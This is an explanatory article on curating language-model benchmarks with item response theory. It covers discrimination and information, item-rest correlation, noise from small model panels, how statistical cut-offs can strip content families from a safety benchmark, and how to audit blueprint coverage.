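# Balancing item statistics, content coverage and redundancy when curating a language-model benchmark

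## What a benchmark samples and what item statistics say

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions, prompts or scenarios, called items, and a rule for scoring the models' outputs. Developers and outside evaluators use benchmarks to compare systems, track a system through training and support claims about safety. Benchmark builders usually write or collect more items than they release. The full collection is the candidate pool, the items they keep are the retained set, and choosing those items is called curation.

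To compute item statistics, the builders first run some language models on the whole pool and record the scores in a response matrix, with one row per model and one column per item. The matrix below is an invented example for a pool of "reasoning" items, where 1 marks a correct answer.

| | Item 1 (arithmetic) | Item 2 (arithmetic) | Item 3 (arithmetic) | Item 4 (logic) | Item 5 (causal) | Item 6 (analogy) |
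|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Real response matrices have far more items than models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from up to 192 language models on 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on 20,986 items. Human testing tends to have thousands of test-takers and far fewer items, and this difference causes much of the trouble with item statistics for language models.

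The number of rows can also overstate the evidence. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and entered each repeated run of a model as a separate respondent, so ten runs of one model would fill ten rows. Land and Bikel were stricter and chose only models whose answer patterns correlated below 0.8 with one another.

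### The sample and the claim

People care about a benchmark score mostly for what it suggests about performance outside the benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, distinguishes two generalisations that a score can support. The first is that a model that answered 430 of 500 questions correctly will probably do about as well on further questions of the same kind. The second, that the model reasons well, is a much larger step. It extends the score to a construct, the general property that the benchmark is meant to measure, and therefore to other wordings, other task formats and the conditions of actual use. More items and tighter confidence intervals strengthen only the first generalisation.

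The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines reliability as the consistency of measurements when testers repeat the procedure. Benchmark papers often neglect it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

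A reliable score can still support a false claim. The AIMS chapter describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings hardly change between runs. Its builders took the items from a popular tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are exactly those that trained on the site, so the scores measure memory of particular solutions.

Content validity is the degree to which a benchmark's items represent the whole domain it claims to cover. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, it rests on expert judgement rather than statistical analysis. Domain experts review the definition of the construct, read the item pool and assess what is missing. AI evaluators often skip this step and build benchmarks from whatever data are available. A "reasoning" benchmark built this way may consist of arithmetic word problems, with no logical, causal, analogical or spatial reasoning. Psychometricians call this failure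 construct underrepresentation. They distinguish it from construct-irrelevant variance, in which something outside the construct affects the scores, such as the formatting of a question or the position of the right answer in a list.

Whether a set of items underrepresents its construct depends on what the set is claimed to measure. Messick (1995), a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores rather than of the test itself. A set of arithmetic word problems may be a fair sample of arithmetic but a very poor sample of reasoning. Its builders can fix the mismatch by adding items or by choosing a narrower name, which takes much less work.

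### The two-parameter logistic model

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human tests. It treats each response as depending on both the respondent and the item. The version that matters most here is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the chance that a language model gives the scored response, which may be a correct answer, a refusal or a cooperative move in a game. The latent trait, θ, is the model's unobserved ability or tendency. The item's difficulty, b, is the trait level at which a model has a 50% chance of giving the scored response. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance changes as the trait rises. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

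If an item has b = 0 and a = 2, a language model at θ = 1 has a 0.88 chance of answering correctly and one at θ = −1 has a 0.12 chance, a gap of 76 percentage points. If a = 0.5, the chances are 0.62 and 0.38, a gap of 24 points. You can't see this difference from the pass rate alone. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that two problems that the same fraction of models solve need not be equally informative. Items 2 and 5 in the invented matrix are an extreme case. Three of the five models pass each item, but the strong models pass item 2 and the weak ones pass item 5. Analysts usually restrict a to positive values, so the estimated a for an item like item 5 tends to be close to zero.

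Software estimates the unobserved parameters θ, a and b together by searching for the values that make the observed matrix most probable. The scale is arbitrary, since adding the same constant to every θ and every b changes no prediction. Land and Bikel therefore fix the average trait of their models near 0 and its standard deviation near 1. On such a scale, "b = 1" describes an item whose difficulty matches a model one standard deviation above the group's average, so the item's b would change with a different group of models.

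The word "difficulty" can mislead when the trait being measured is a tendency. In most of the harmful-request benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, the scored response is a refusal, so a "difficult" item is a request that only the stricter models refuse.

The trait is whatever the items share, and the benchmark's builders choose its name. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 1,000 puzzles meant to test basic deduction, in which the solver works out which animal a character fears. Their factor analysis, a method closely related to item response theory, grouped the items into three clusters, largely by correct answer (sheep, mouse, cat or wolf). The models' performance depended partly on a bias toward certain animals.

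The 2PL also assumes that one trait drives all the responses in a fit. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted six capability benchmarks separately because a single fit across all six and fits with several traits both gave worse results. On the eight safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities and three explained 77%. Models that score high on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, tend to score low on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A joint fit with a single trait would make good items from one of those benchmarks look defective. Lin and colleagues fitted each task family, such as one role in a bargaining game, separately.

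Some responses have more than two ordered levels, such as a low, middling or high offer in a bargaining game. Lin and colleagues used a graded version of the model for such responses. In a graded model, an item typically keeps one discrimination but has several thresholds instead of one difficulty. Each threshold is the trait value at which a language model has a 50% chance of responding at a given level or higher, so an item with three levels has two thresholds. The thresholds should rise in the same order as the levels, and Lin and colleagues accepted a fit only if they did.

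### Why two parameters

The 2PL is in the middle of the four models in the table, and each model after the first contains the one above it as a special case.

| Model | Chance of the scored response | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1PL (Rasch) | σ(θ − b) | difficulty only |
| 2PL | σ(a(θ − b)) | discrimination a |
| 3PL | c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)) | a floor c, for lucky guesses |
| 4PL | c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)) | a ceiling d, for slips by strong respondents |

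Land and Bikel report that earlier work on language models largely used the 2PL or the 3PL. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give the fullest argument for using the 2PL. They fitted all four models to each of their eight benchmarks. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and a likelihood-ratio test rejected the 1PL's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. The 3PL improved the Akaike criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters, only on HarmBench. The 4PL did not improve it on any benchmark. On several, the 4PL fitted worse than the 3PL, which is a special case of it, and this can happen only when the fitting procedure fails to find the best parameter values. Such a failure is unsurprising when fitting up to about 5,000 parameters to some 170 rows.

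The case against the 1PL is less clear than the case against the richer models. The Bayesian criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, favoured the 1PL on seven of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty. They also give a reason of convenience, which is that equal discriminations would remove the weighting their item selection relies on.

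Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, give stronger evidence for the simple model. They fitted the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL to about 100 language models on two translated benchmarks, one of school mathematics in eleven languages and one of multiple-choice exam questions in seven. The 2PL and 3PL mostly fitted better within a language, but their discrimination estimates barely carried over from one language to another. On the mathematics items, agreement between languages was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale from 0 to 1.

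Dhar and colleagues then kept the most informative half of the items under each model. On the mathematics items, the 1PL and 2PL halves had about 57% of their items in common in the median language, only a little more than the roughly 50% expected by chance. The 1PL halves also preserved the ranking of language models better. For language models left out of the fit, rankings from the 1PL halves had a correlation with the full ranking of 0.97 in mathematics and 1.00 on the exam questions, compared with 0.95 and 0.83 for the 2PL halves.

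Discrimination estimates are also unreliable within one language when they come from few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and refitted those items in the other. On HarmBench, the items kept 38% of their apparent discrimination. With a prior, a constraint that pulls extreme estimates toward ordinary values, they kept 76%. A 2PL with such a prior is a reasonable default for one language and one group of models, provided that nobody treats small differences in the discrimination parameter a as real.

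When strong models systematically miss an item's reference answer, the 2PL can only fit the item as hard or weakly discriminating, whereas the 4PL can fit it with a low ceiling. Land and Bikel used this idea to build an indicator that compares two fits for each item, one in which the strongest models eventually agree with the reference answer and one in which they eventually disagree with it. Of the 200 items that the indicator ranked most suspect, 95% had a wrong reference answer according to a consensus of strong language models rather than human experts, so the figure deserves some caution.

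### Item information

Discrimination and difficulty combine into a single measure of how much an item helps. Item information, which statisticians call Fisher information, is

I = a²P(1 − P)

and it measures how much the item reduces uncertainty about θ at a given trait level. P(1 − P) is largest when P = 0.5, which happens at θ = b. There it equals 0.25, so I = a²/4. An item with a = 2 carries 1.0, an item with a = 1 carries 0.25, and an item with a = 0.5 carries 0.0625. One item with a = 2 therefore counts as much as sixteen items with a = 0.5.

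Under the 2PL, information adds up across items, and the standard error of the trait estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.5 therefore requires total information of 4. At the value of θ where the items are most informative, reaching that total takes four items with a = 2 or sixty-four with a = 0.5. Information adds up this way only if responses are independent once θ is fixed, and near-duplicate items violate that assumption.

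These figures apply to models right at the item's difficulty. Further away the ordering changes.

| Distance between θ and b | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.037 |

An item with high discrimination (a) is informative over a narrow range of ability. An item with a = 2 carries about a quarter of the information of one with a = 0.5 when ability is three units from their difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model whose ability climbs steadily through training and tracked the items of HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark. The most informative items were very easy at the start of training and very difficult at the end. A curator who ranks a pool by information must therefore specify which models the ranking is for, and a ranking made for last year's models may not suit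 this year's.

Because the formula squares a, it also magnifies estimation errors. If the fit overstates a by 50%, it overstates the information by 125%. The formula has no term for subject matter, so two arithmetic items and one item on causal reasoning all enter it in the same way.

### Item-rest correlation when models are few

Fitting the 2PL requires a fair number of models. If every model above some ability level passes an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the estimate of the discrimination parameter a grows without limit. This often happens by chance in a small matrix.

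The item-rest correlation is a simpler statistic that avoids the problem. It is the Pearson correlation between the models' scores on one item and their total scores on all the other items. For item 2 in the invented matrix, the item scores are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and the rest scores are 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, so the correlation is 0.65. For item 5, the item scores are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the rest scores are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, so the correlation is −0.87. The correlation is undefined for item 6 because its scores do not vary.

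Jiang and colleagues calculated this correlation for 66 older models on 567 items of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and for 72 newer models on 1,000 items of its successor, MMLU-Pro. One good MMLU item had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations near or below zero, and the models that did well elsewhere did worse on them. MMLU-Pro had far fewer such items, though some remained after its expert review.

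Item-rest correlation is a simple statistic, but it finds outright errors surprisingly well. When Land and Bikel ranked items from lowest correlation to highest, 98 of the first 100 had wrong reference answers, the same proportion as with their 4PL indicator. The indicator did better over the first 200, where 95% of its items had wrong answers, against 88% for the correlation. They also used the correlation as a first filter and set the ability scale using only items above 0.2.

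A cut-off of 0.2 is unreliable when the matrix is very small. With twenty models, the correlation for a worthless item has a standard error of about 0.23, so many worthless items will pass and some decent ones will fail. With 114 models, the standard error falls to about 0.09. Even with many models, a filter can remove informative content because the statistic compares each item with the rest of the pool. A sound item on a topic that the rest of the pool barely covers can score as badly as a broken one.

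### What model fit checks

A curator can check the fit of a 2PL by comparing the responses it predicts with the responses in the matrix. In the common Bayesian form, the analyst simulates matrices from the estimated θ, a and b, and measures how far their pass rates are from the observed ones. Lin and colleagues report average errors between 0.019 and 0.067 for the seven task families in their candidate pool, well within the limit they had set. A stricter check is to hide some responses during fitting and predict them afterwards. Land and Bikel did this and found that their model predicted well, with the remaining errors concentrated in the parts of the data with many wrong reference answers.

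Good fit means that the chosen curves describe the columns in the matrix, but it is not evidence about missing columns. Suppose the builders of the invented pool had written only items 1 to 3. On these items, every model passes everything that a weaker model passes, and the three columns would fit better than the full set of six. The "reasoning" benchmark would then contain only arithmetic, and no fit statistic would show this gap, because fit is calculated only from responses to items in the pool.

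Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark can fit well and still overrepresent a small part of the behaviour it is meant to cover. In their own results, for example, the seven task families come from five games. The dataset also includes a sealed-bid auction and a guessing game known as the beauty contest, but the published fit results omit both, so the low errors are no evidence about them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly caution that a shortened test that reproduces the full benchmark's scores covers no more than the full benchmark did, and may provide little evidence about safety in deployment.

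### Three questions about every candidate

Discrimination, information or item-rest correlation, computed from the response matrix, can show whether an item measures well, at least for models like those in the matrix's rows. To judge whether the item covers something the benchmark needs, somebody has to read it and compare it with a blueprint, a statement of what the benchmark must contain. Checking whether it repeats another item takes both the text and the responses, since two items can look different and draw the same answers from every model. These three criteria often conflict. In the invented pool, item 6 fails outright as a measure, but it is the only analogy problem. Item 3 separates the models well, but it is the third arithmetic item.

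## What goes wrong when items are chosen by their statistics alone

The simplest way to curate a pool is to rank its items by discrimination, information or item-rest correlation and keep the highest-ranked ones. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) summarises a similar rule from human testing: an item whose scores correlate weakly with total scores is a poor measure of the latent trait and may need to be removed. For language models, the rule has a problem even before content is considered, because the statistics come from so few models.

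### Luck at the top of the ranking

An item's estimated discrimination is its true discrimination plus an error. When a curator sorts thousands of items by this estimate, the top items tend to have large positive errors, so their estimates fall when remeasured on other models.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this drop with their split-half test on HarmBench. They also ran the test on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, where the top 25 items lost even more discrimination. The table shows the share of discrimination that those items kept in the other half of the models, averaged over ten random splits.

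| Benchmark | Ordinary fit | Fit with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Because information depends on the square of discrimination, an item that keeps 28% of its discrimination keeps only about 8% of its peak information. A curator who planned a test around ten such items would need nearly 130 of them to reach the expected precision.

Part of the improvement with priors comes from the first half, where the top items now have lower, more realistic figures. The test therefore supports using priors when reporting discrimination, but it doesn't show that priors help a curator find better items.

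Dhar and colleagues refitted the 2PL on separate halves of their roughly 100 models and found that the item parameters agreed strongly within a language. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because agreement can be strong across a whole benchmark even when the 25 most extreme items become less extreme. A curator who keeps only the top of the ranking depends on those extreme items.

The half-length tests that Dhar and colleagues built also show that using discrimination can make item selection worse. When they chose the exam questions without discrimination, using only the 2PL's difficulty estimates, the correlation with the full ranking rose from 0.83 to 0.93. Both selections beat a random half, which reached only about 0.7. In mathematics the correlation rose only from 0.95 to 0.97, and a random half did about as well. Noise is one plausible reason why discrimination made the selection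 worse. Another is that the discriminating items were narrower in content, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Some analyses use far fewer models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 items from the responses of twelve models. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so most of the items must have exactly the same pattern as another item. When the researchers refitted their statistical model on random subsets of the items to check stability, the new discrimination estimates correlated between 0.74 and 0.82 with the originals. But every refit used the same twelve models, so the check is weak evidence that another twelve would produce the same ranking. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately combined eight strong models with four weak ones, so a high discrimination may mean only that the strong models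 pass the item and the weak ones fail it.

A larger panel of models doesn't guarantee a usable fit either. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) had results from 2,211 models on six large benchmarks, but a standard item response theory package failed to converge on four of the benchmarks.

### Relatives and repeated runs

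Adding models reduces the noise slowly. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations (*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, 2026), the error in item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. Repeated runs of the same model can reduce the noise in its results, but, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, they add no independent test-takers. If a curator gives each run its own row, as Lin and colleagues did, the software will treat one model's peculiarities as a pattern that several respondents share.

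Including several models from one family causes a milder form of the same problem. These models share training data, and often one is a modified copy of another, so they tend to miss the same items. If a panel of 100 models consists of twenty families of five, and errors within a family correlate at 0.5, the standard formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of 100/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33 independent models.

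Real panels contain such clusters. Takayama and Shimizu plotted thousands of leaderboard entries on a politics section of MMLU, and the points fell into separate curved bands, one made up mostly of models derived from Mistral's. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and 19 come from Mistral. A random split puts related models in both halves, so even the 68% and 76% in the table may be too high for models from a developer not represented in the panel.

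Curators can sometimes get more information from each model by using the probability it assigns to each answer option instead of a right-or-wrong score. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, which started with 100 models with right-or-wrong scores, adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the error slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong scores. This result assumes that the probabilities are less noisy than the right-or-wrong scores. Some commercial models don't provide the probabilities, and for some reasoning models they aren't available in a usable form.

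### How a cut-off narrows a pool

Suppose now that noise is no problem because the panel is enormous. Selection by statistics can still ruin a benchmark. Take an invented pool of 60 "safety" items in three families:

- A: 40 items on refusing harmful requests
- B: 10 items on answering harmless requests that look harmful
- C: 10 items on truthfulness

Each item's scores are standardised to have a variance of 1 across models. They correlate 0.6 with the trait for the item's family (a loading of 0.6), so two items from the same family correlate 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so traits A and B correlate −0.7, and an item from A correlates 0.36 × −0.7 = −0.252 with an item from B. Trait C is independent of the other two.

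All sixty items measure their own trait equally well, but their item-rest correlations are very different.

| Family | Covariance with the other 59 items | Standard deviation of the other 59 | Item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 × 0.36 − 10 × 0.252 = 11.52 | 21.5 | 0.54 |
| B | 9 × 0.36 − 40 × 0.252 = −6.84 | 22.3 | −0.31 |
| C | 9 × 0.36 = 3.24 | 21.8 | 0.148 |

A cut-off of 0.15 deletes every item in B and C, even though it is more lenient than the 0.2 Land and Bikel used for their first filter. The items in C fall just below the cut-off, so in a panel of ordinary size about half of them would survive the first pass by chance. But if five of them remain alongside the forty items from A, their expected correlation drops to 0.06, and a second pass would remove most of them.

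Meanwhile the usual measure of reliability improves. Cronbach's alpha estimates how consistent a set of k items is from the share of the total score's variance that comes from items varying together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Alpha is 0 when the items are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. The full pool's total score has a variance of 484.8, which gives an alpha of 0.89. For the forty items from A, the variance is 601.6 and alpha is 0.96. The builders could accurately report that the benchmark is now a third shorter and more reliable.

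Suppose safety means the average of the three traits. Its correlation with the benchmark's total score falls from 0.54 to 0.23. A model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, would now get full marks. Even the original 0.54 is poor, because A supplies two thirds of the items and B partly cancels A. This problem could not be detected from the alpha of 0.89.

The mix of the pool affects which items the cut-off deletes. With twenty items in each family and everything else unchanged, the item-rest correlations would be 0.11 for A and B and 0.43 for C. The same cut-off would then delete all forty items about refusal and leave a truthfulness test, and alpha would rise from 0.79 to 0.92.

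A curator could raise family B's item-rest correlation to 0.45 in the original pool by reversing its scoring, so that refusing a harmless request counts as 1. But the total score would then reward models for refusing everything, so it would be a reasonable measure of strictness but a bad measure of safety.

### Three abilities in eight safety benchmarks

The invented correlations are close to real ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the separate abilities of 134 models on each of the eight safety benchmarks and settled on three factors. The second factor raised the share of variance explained from 47% to 69%, and the third raised it to 77%.

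| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests), with OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful) at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) and Do-Not-Answer (harmful requests) |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench (harmful requests) and Health-ORSC (health-related requests) |

Ability on HarmBench correlates at 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, and both correlate negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77). Refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost uncorrelated (0.01).

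There is strong evidence against a single safety trait, but weaker evidence for exactly three. A direct fit to the individual items also decisively rejected one trait, but one of its two criteria favored two traits. The third factor may partly reflect the scoring method, because the two benchmarks that share it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones of the eight scored by string matching. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the pattern rather than validated constructs.

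In a single-trait fit to all the items, HarmBench loaded at +0.92 and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64. Under the usual ban on negative discriminations, which Qu and colleagues also impose, a single-trait fit would push the discriminations of many OR-Bench-Hard items toward zero. OR-Bench-Hard supplies 1,318 of the suite's 5,067 usable items, so about a quarter of the suite could look worthless because it measures excessive refusal.

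### Loevinger's attenuation paradox

Jane Loevinger, an American psychologist, argued in 1954 that making a test's items correlate more strongly with one another raises its reliability but, past a certain point, lowers its validity. She called this the attenuation paradox. It is a paradox because random error attenuates, or weakens, the correlation between a test score and anything else, so a more reliable test would seem to be a more valid one.

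An invented test of forty items illustrates this. Every item's difficulty equals the average model's ability, and abilities follow a normal distribution. Only the discrimination changes from row to row. The values are approximate.

| Discrimination of every item | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation of total score with true ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 1.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
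| 5.2 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In the last row, every model above the average passes all forty items and every model below it fails all forty. The test is perfectly consistent, but it produces only two scores, as a single item would. It can't distinguish a slightly above-average model from the best one.

Choosing discriminating items causes trouble when they all have the same difficulty. A curator can avoid this by spreading the difficulties over the range of models that matter. Ranking items by their information at a single trait level creates the problem, because the highest-ranked items tend to be discriminating ones with difficulties near that level.

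Deleting B and C from the 60-item pool raised alpha from 0.89 to 0.96 but more than halved the correlation with safety. Spreading out the item difficulties would not fix this version of the paradox, because the 40 remaining items could cover every level of difficulty and still measure only refusal.

### Items that every model passes

An item that all models pass, like item 6 in the invented matrix, has no item-rest correlation and no finite difficulty under the 2PL. It adds nothing to a ranking, so analysts drop such items before fitting. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items, 8% of their collection, on which every generative model gave the same answer. The models got most of these right, and a large share were safety items. Dropping them from the fit is sensible, but whether to drop them from the benchmark is a separate decision.

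Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, reports results for twelve models on IndiaFinBench, a benchmark of 406 questions on Indian financial regulation. All twelve passed 143 items and none passed another 5, so 148 items, or 36.5% of the benchmark, do not separate these models.

Pall also counted how many pairs of models each item separates. If k of the twelve models pass an item, it separates k(12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs, so an item that eleven models pass still separates 11 pairs, and one that six pass separates 36. The 134 items that between four and nine models passed account for 69% of all separations. Pall concludes that writing items to cover a domain and writing them to discriminate between systems are different objectives.

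The 143 passed items may still be useful. One of the benchmark's tasks covers rules such as the deadline by which a stock exchange must forward a registration application. A compliance team needs to know that its model gets the deadline right, even if every other model does too. Similarly, if every current model refuses a request for help with a serious crime, the item doesn't help rank them, but it does show that they behave as developers and regulators require.

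An item that every tested model passes can also start to matter later. If twelve out of twelve models pass, the failure rate among similar models could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. New models also sometimes lose a behaviour that earlier ones had. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language-model judges to score conversations in which a user wants emotional support. The score for holding back advice when appropriate fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, while the average over all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32.

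However, a pass by all twelve models is not always evidence of the behaviour. IndiaFinBench has 62 items that ask whether two passages contradict each other, and the right answer to 53 of them is "No". A model that always answers "No" would score 85.5% on this task, so when all twelve models pass an item, it may show only a shared tendency to answer "No". The set of 148 items also depends on the scoring rule, which was strict string matching. When Pall had another language model judge the answers, it rejected some that string matching had accepted.

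It is reasonable to read the items that every model passes and sort them by content. Those that document a required behaviour can go into a separate checklist, where each failure is reported individually and no item counts towards the ranking score. A few items per requirement may be enough, since running all 143 on every new model costs money. Items that a model can pass by habit need rewriting or removal. For items that no model passes, the first step is to check the reference answer, because Land and Bikel treat unanimous disagreement with it as a sign of a labelling error.

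Removing the unanimous items from the ranking score also makes the differences between models easier to read, without changing the models' order. The best and worst models on IndiaFinBench are 59 items apart, which is 14.5 percentage points on the full benchmark and 22.9 points on the 258 items that separate models.

### Calibrating within families

The curator in the 60-item example arguably should not have pooled the three families. If each item is compared only with the others in its own family, the item-rest correlations become 0.59 for A and 0.55 for B and C, and no item falls below the usual cut-offs. The curator can then report three scores or combine them with explicit weights. An equal-weighted average of the three family scores would correlate 0.89 with safety as the builders defined it, compared with 0.54 for the simple total of all 60 items.

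This reply is largely right. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated each of their eight benchmarks separately, as Lin and colleagues did with their task families. Their theoretical justification is that if each item depends only on its own benchmark's trait, separate calibration loses no information about the items, even when the traits are correlated. Pooling also made rankings less accurate in their data. A short test built for truthfulness alone ranked models on TruthfulQA with a correlation of 0.73, against 0.60 for a test that spread the same number of items over all eight benchmarks.

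Even when each subject is calibrated separately, applying the same discrimination cut-off to all of them can distort a benchmark's content coverage. Takayama and Shimizu fitted each MMLU subject on its own, using mostly entries from an archived leaderboard of open models. Deleting every item with an estimated discrimination of zero would remove 225 of the 470 items in three mathematics subjects, but only 5 of the 193 in high school government and politics. The mathematics items were hard for those models, and might well distinguish between stronger ones.

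The larger limitation is that someone must list the families before anyone can calibrate within them. Labels are an imperfect guide to these families. Do-Not-Answer is a set of harmful requests, so a curator would naturally group it with HarmBench, but its scores tracked TruthfulQA's. Factor analysis can suggest groups, but it can also group items by something irrelevant, as it did with the animal puzzles that Jiang and colleagues examined. It also needs several items from a family to detect it, so it can't find a family that the pool lacks.

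If the list of families is wrong, the original problem recurs within a family. Suppose the builders of the 60-item pool had recognised only two families and classed the truthfulness items as refusal items. Within that merged family, each truthfulness item would have an item-rest correlation of 0.13, so all ten would fall below the 0.15 cut-off and be deleted.

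## Auditing the coverage of task families and scenarios

A curator gets the list of task families needed for calibration from a content audit, in which people read the items and compare them with the blueprint. The blueprint is a table of the required content and its proportions, which the builders set before selecting items.

### The steps of an audit

Take an invented benchmark of honesty in AI assistants. Its builders have 200 candidate items and will keep 60. Their audit has six steps.

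1. Define the behaviour. The builders write down what counts as honesty and what they leave out. They might include admitting a mistake and exclude tact.
2. Write the blueprint. They list the task families and give each a target share. They do this before looking at item statistics, because anyone who already knows that a family discriminates badly will be tempted to call it unimportant.
3. Label the items. Two raters work from written definitions and assign every item to a family, without seeing each other's labels or the item statistics. They settle disagreements afterwards.
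4. Count the items in each cell. A cell is one family, or one combination of a family with another feature, such as high stakes.
5. Compare the counts with the target shares, and write new items for the thin cells.
6. Repeat the count on the retained set.

The table shows how the last count might come out if the builders skipped the new items and selected purely on discrimination.

| Task family | Target for 60 items | Candidate pool (200) | Retained set (60) |
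|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting a mistake | 15 | 44 | 9 |
| Admitting ignorance | 12 | 62 | 27 |
| Correcting a user's false belief | 12 | 50 | 18 |
| Reporting bad results | 9 | 20 | 4 |
| Disclosing a conflict of interest | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| Refusing to help deceive someone else | 6 | 10 | 0 |

Auditing only the pool would have missed the imbalance in the retained set. The pool had enough items to meet the target in every family, but the retained set has none on deceiving someone else, and nearly half of its items are about admitting ignorance.

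Filters unrelated to item discrimination can also shift the mix of content. Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, crossed 12 subject areas with three cognitive levels (recall, conceptual understanding and applied reasoning) and aimed for 33 or 34 items in each cell. A language model wrote the items, and automated checks and three judge models filtered them. The final middle-school set had about 95% of the planned conceptual and applied items but only 81% of the planned recall items. The loss did little harm, since the smallest cell still holds 22 items, and readers can see it because the paper prints the counts.

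### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of cells with at least one item. In the honesty example, this share falls from 6 out of 6 to 5 out of 6.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, applied this measure to 43 benchmarks for AI agents. They mapped the tasks to O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and work activities. Together the benchmarks covered 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills, which matches 13 of the catalogue's 23 job families and 35 of its 41 skills. Benchmark size was a poor guide to coverage. GDPval, with 220 tasks, covered 47.8% of domains, while WebShop, with 12,251 online shopping tasks, covered 8.7%. The WebShop figure comes from a sample of 300 tasks, which could have missed some rare domains, but probably not enough to account for the difference.

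A cell in a coverage table counts as filled whether it holds one item or a thousand. *MedHELM* (2025), a suite of 35 medical benchmarks, covers all 22 subcategories of its blueprint, but 15 of those subcategories have only one benchmark each.

The effective number of families takes the proportions into account:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of items in each family. Three families with a third of the items each give 3. Shares of 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6 give about 2.4, so the set is roughly equivalent to one with two and a half equal families. The 60-item safety pool from the previous section has those shares, and that section's discrimination cut-off would reduce its effective number to 1. In the honesty example, the blueprint's shares give 5.7, the pool gives 5.0 and the retained set gives 3.7.

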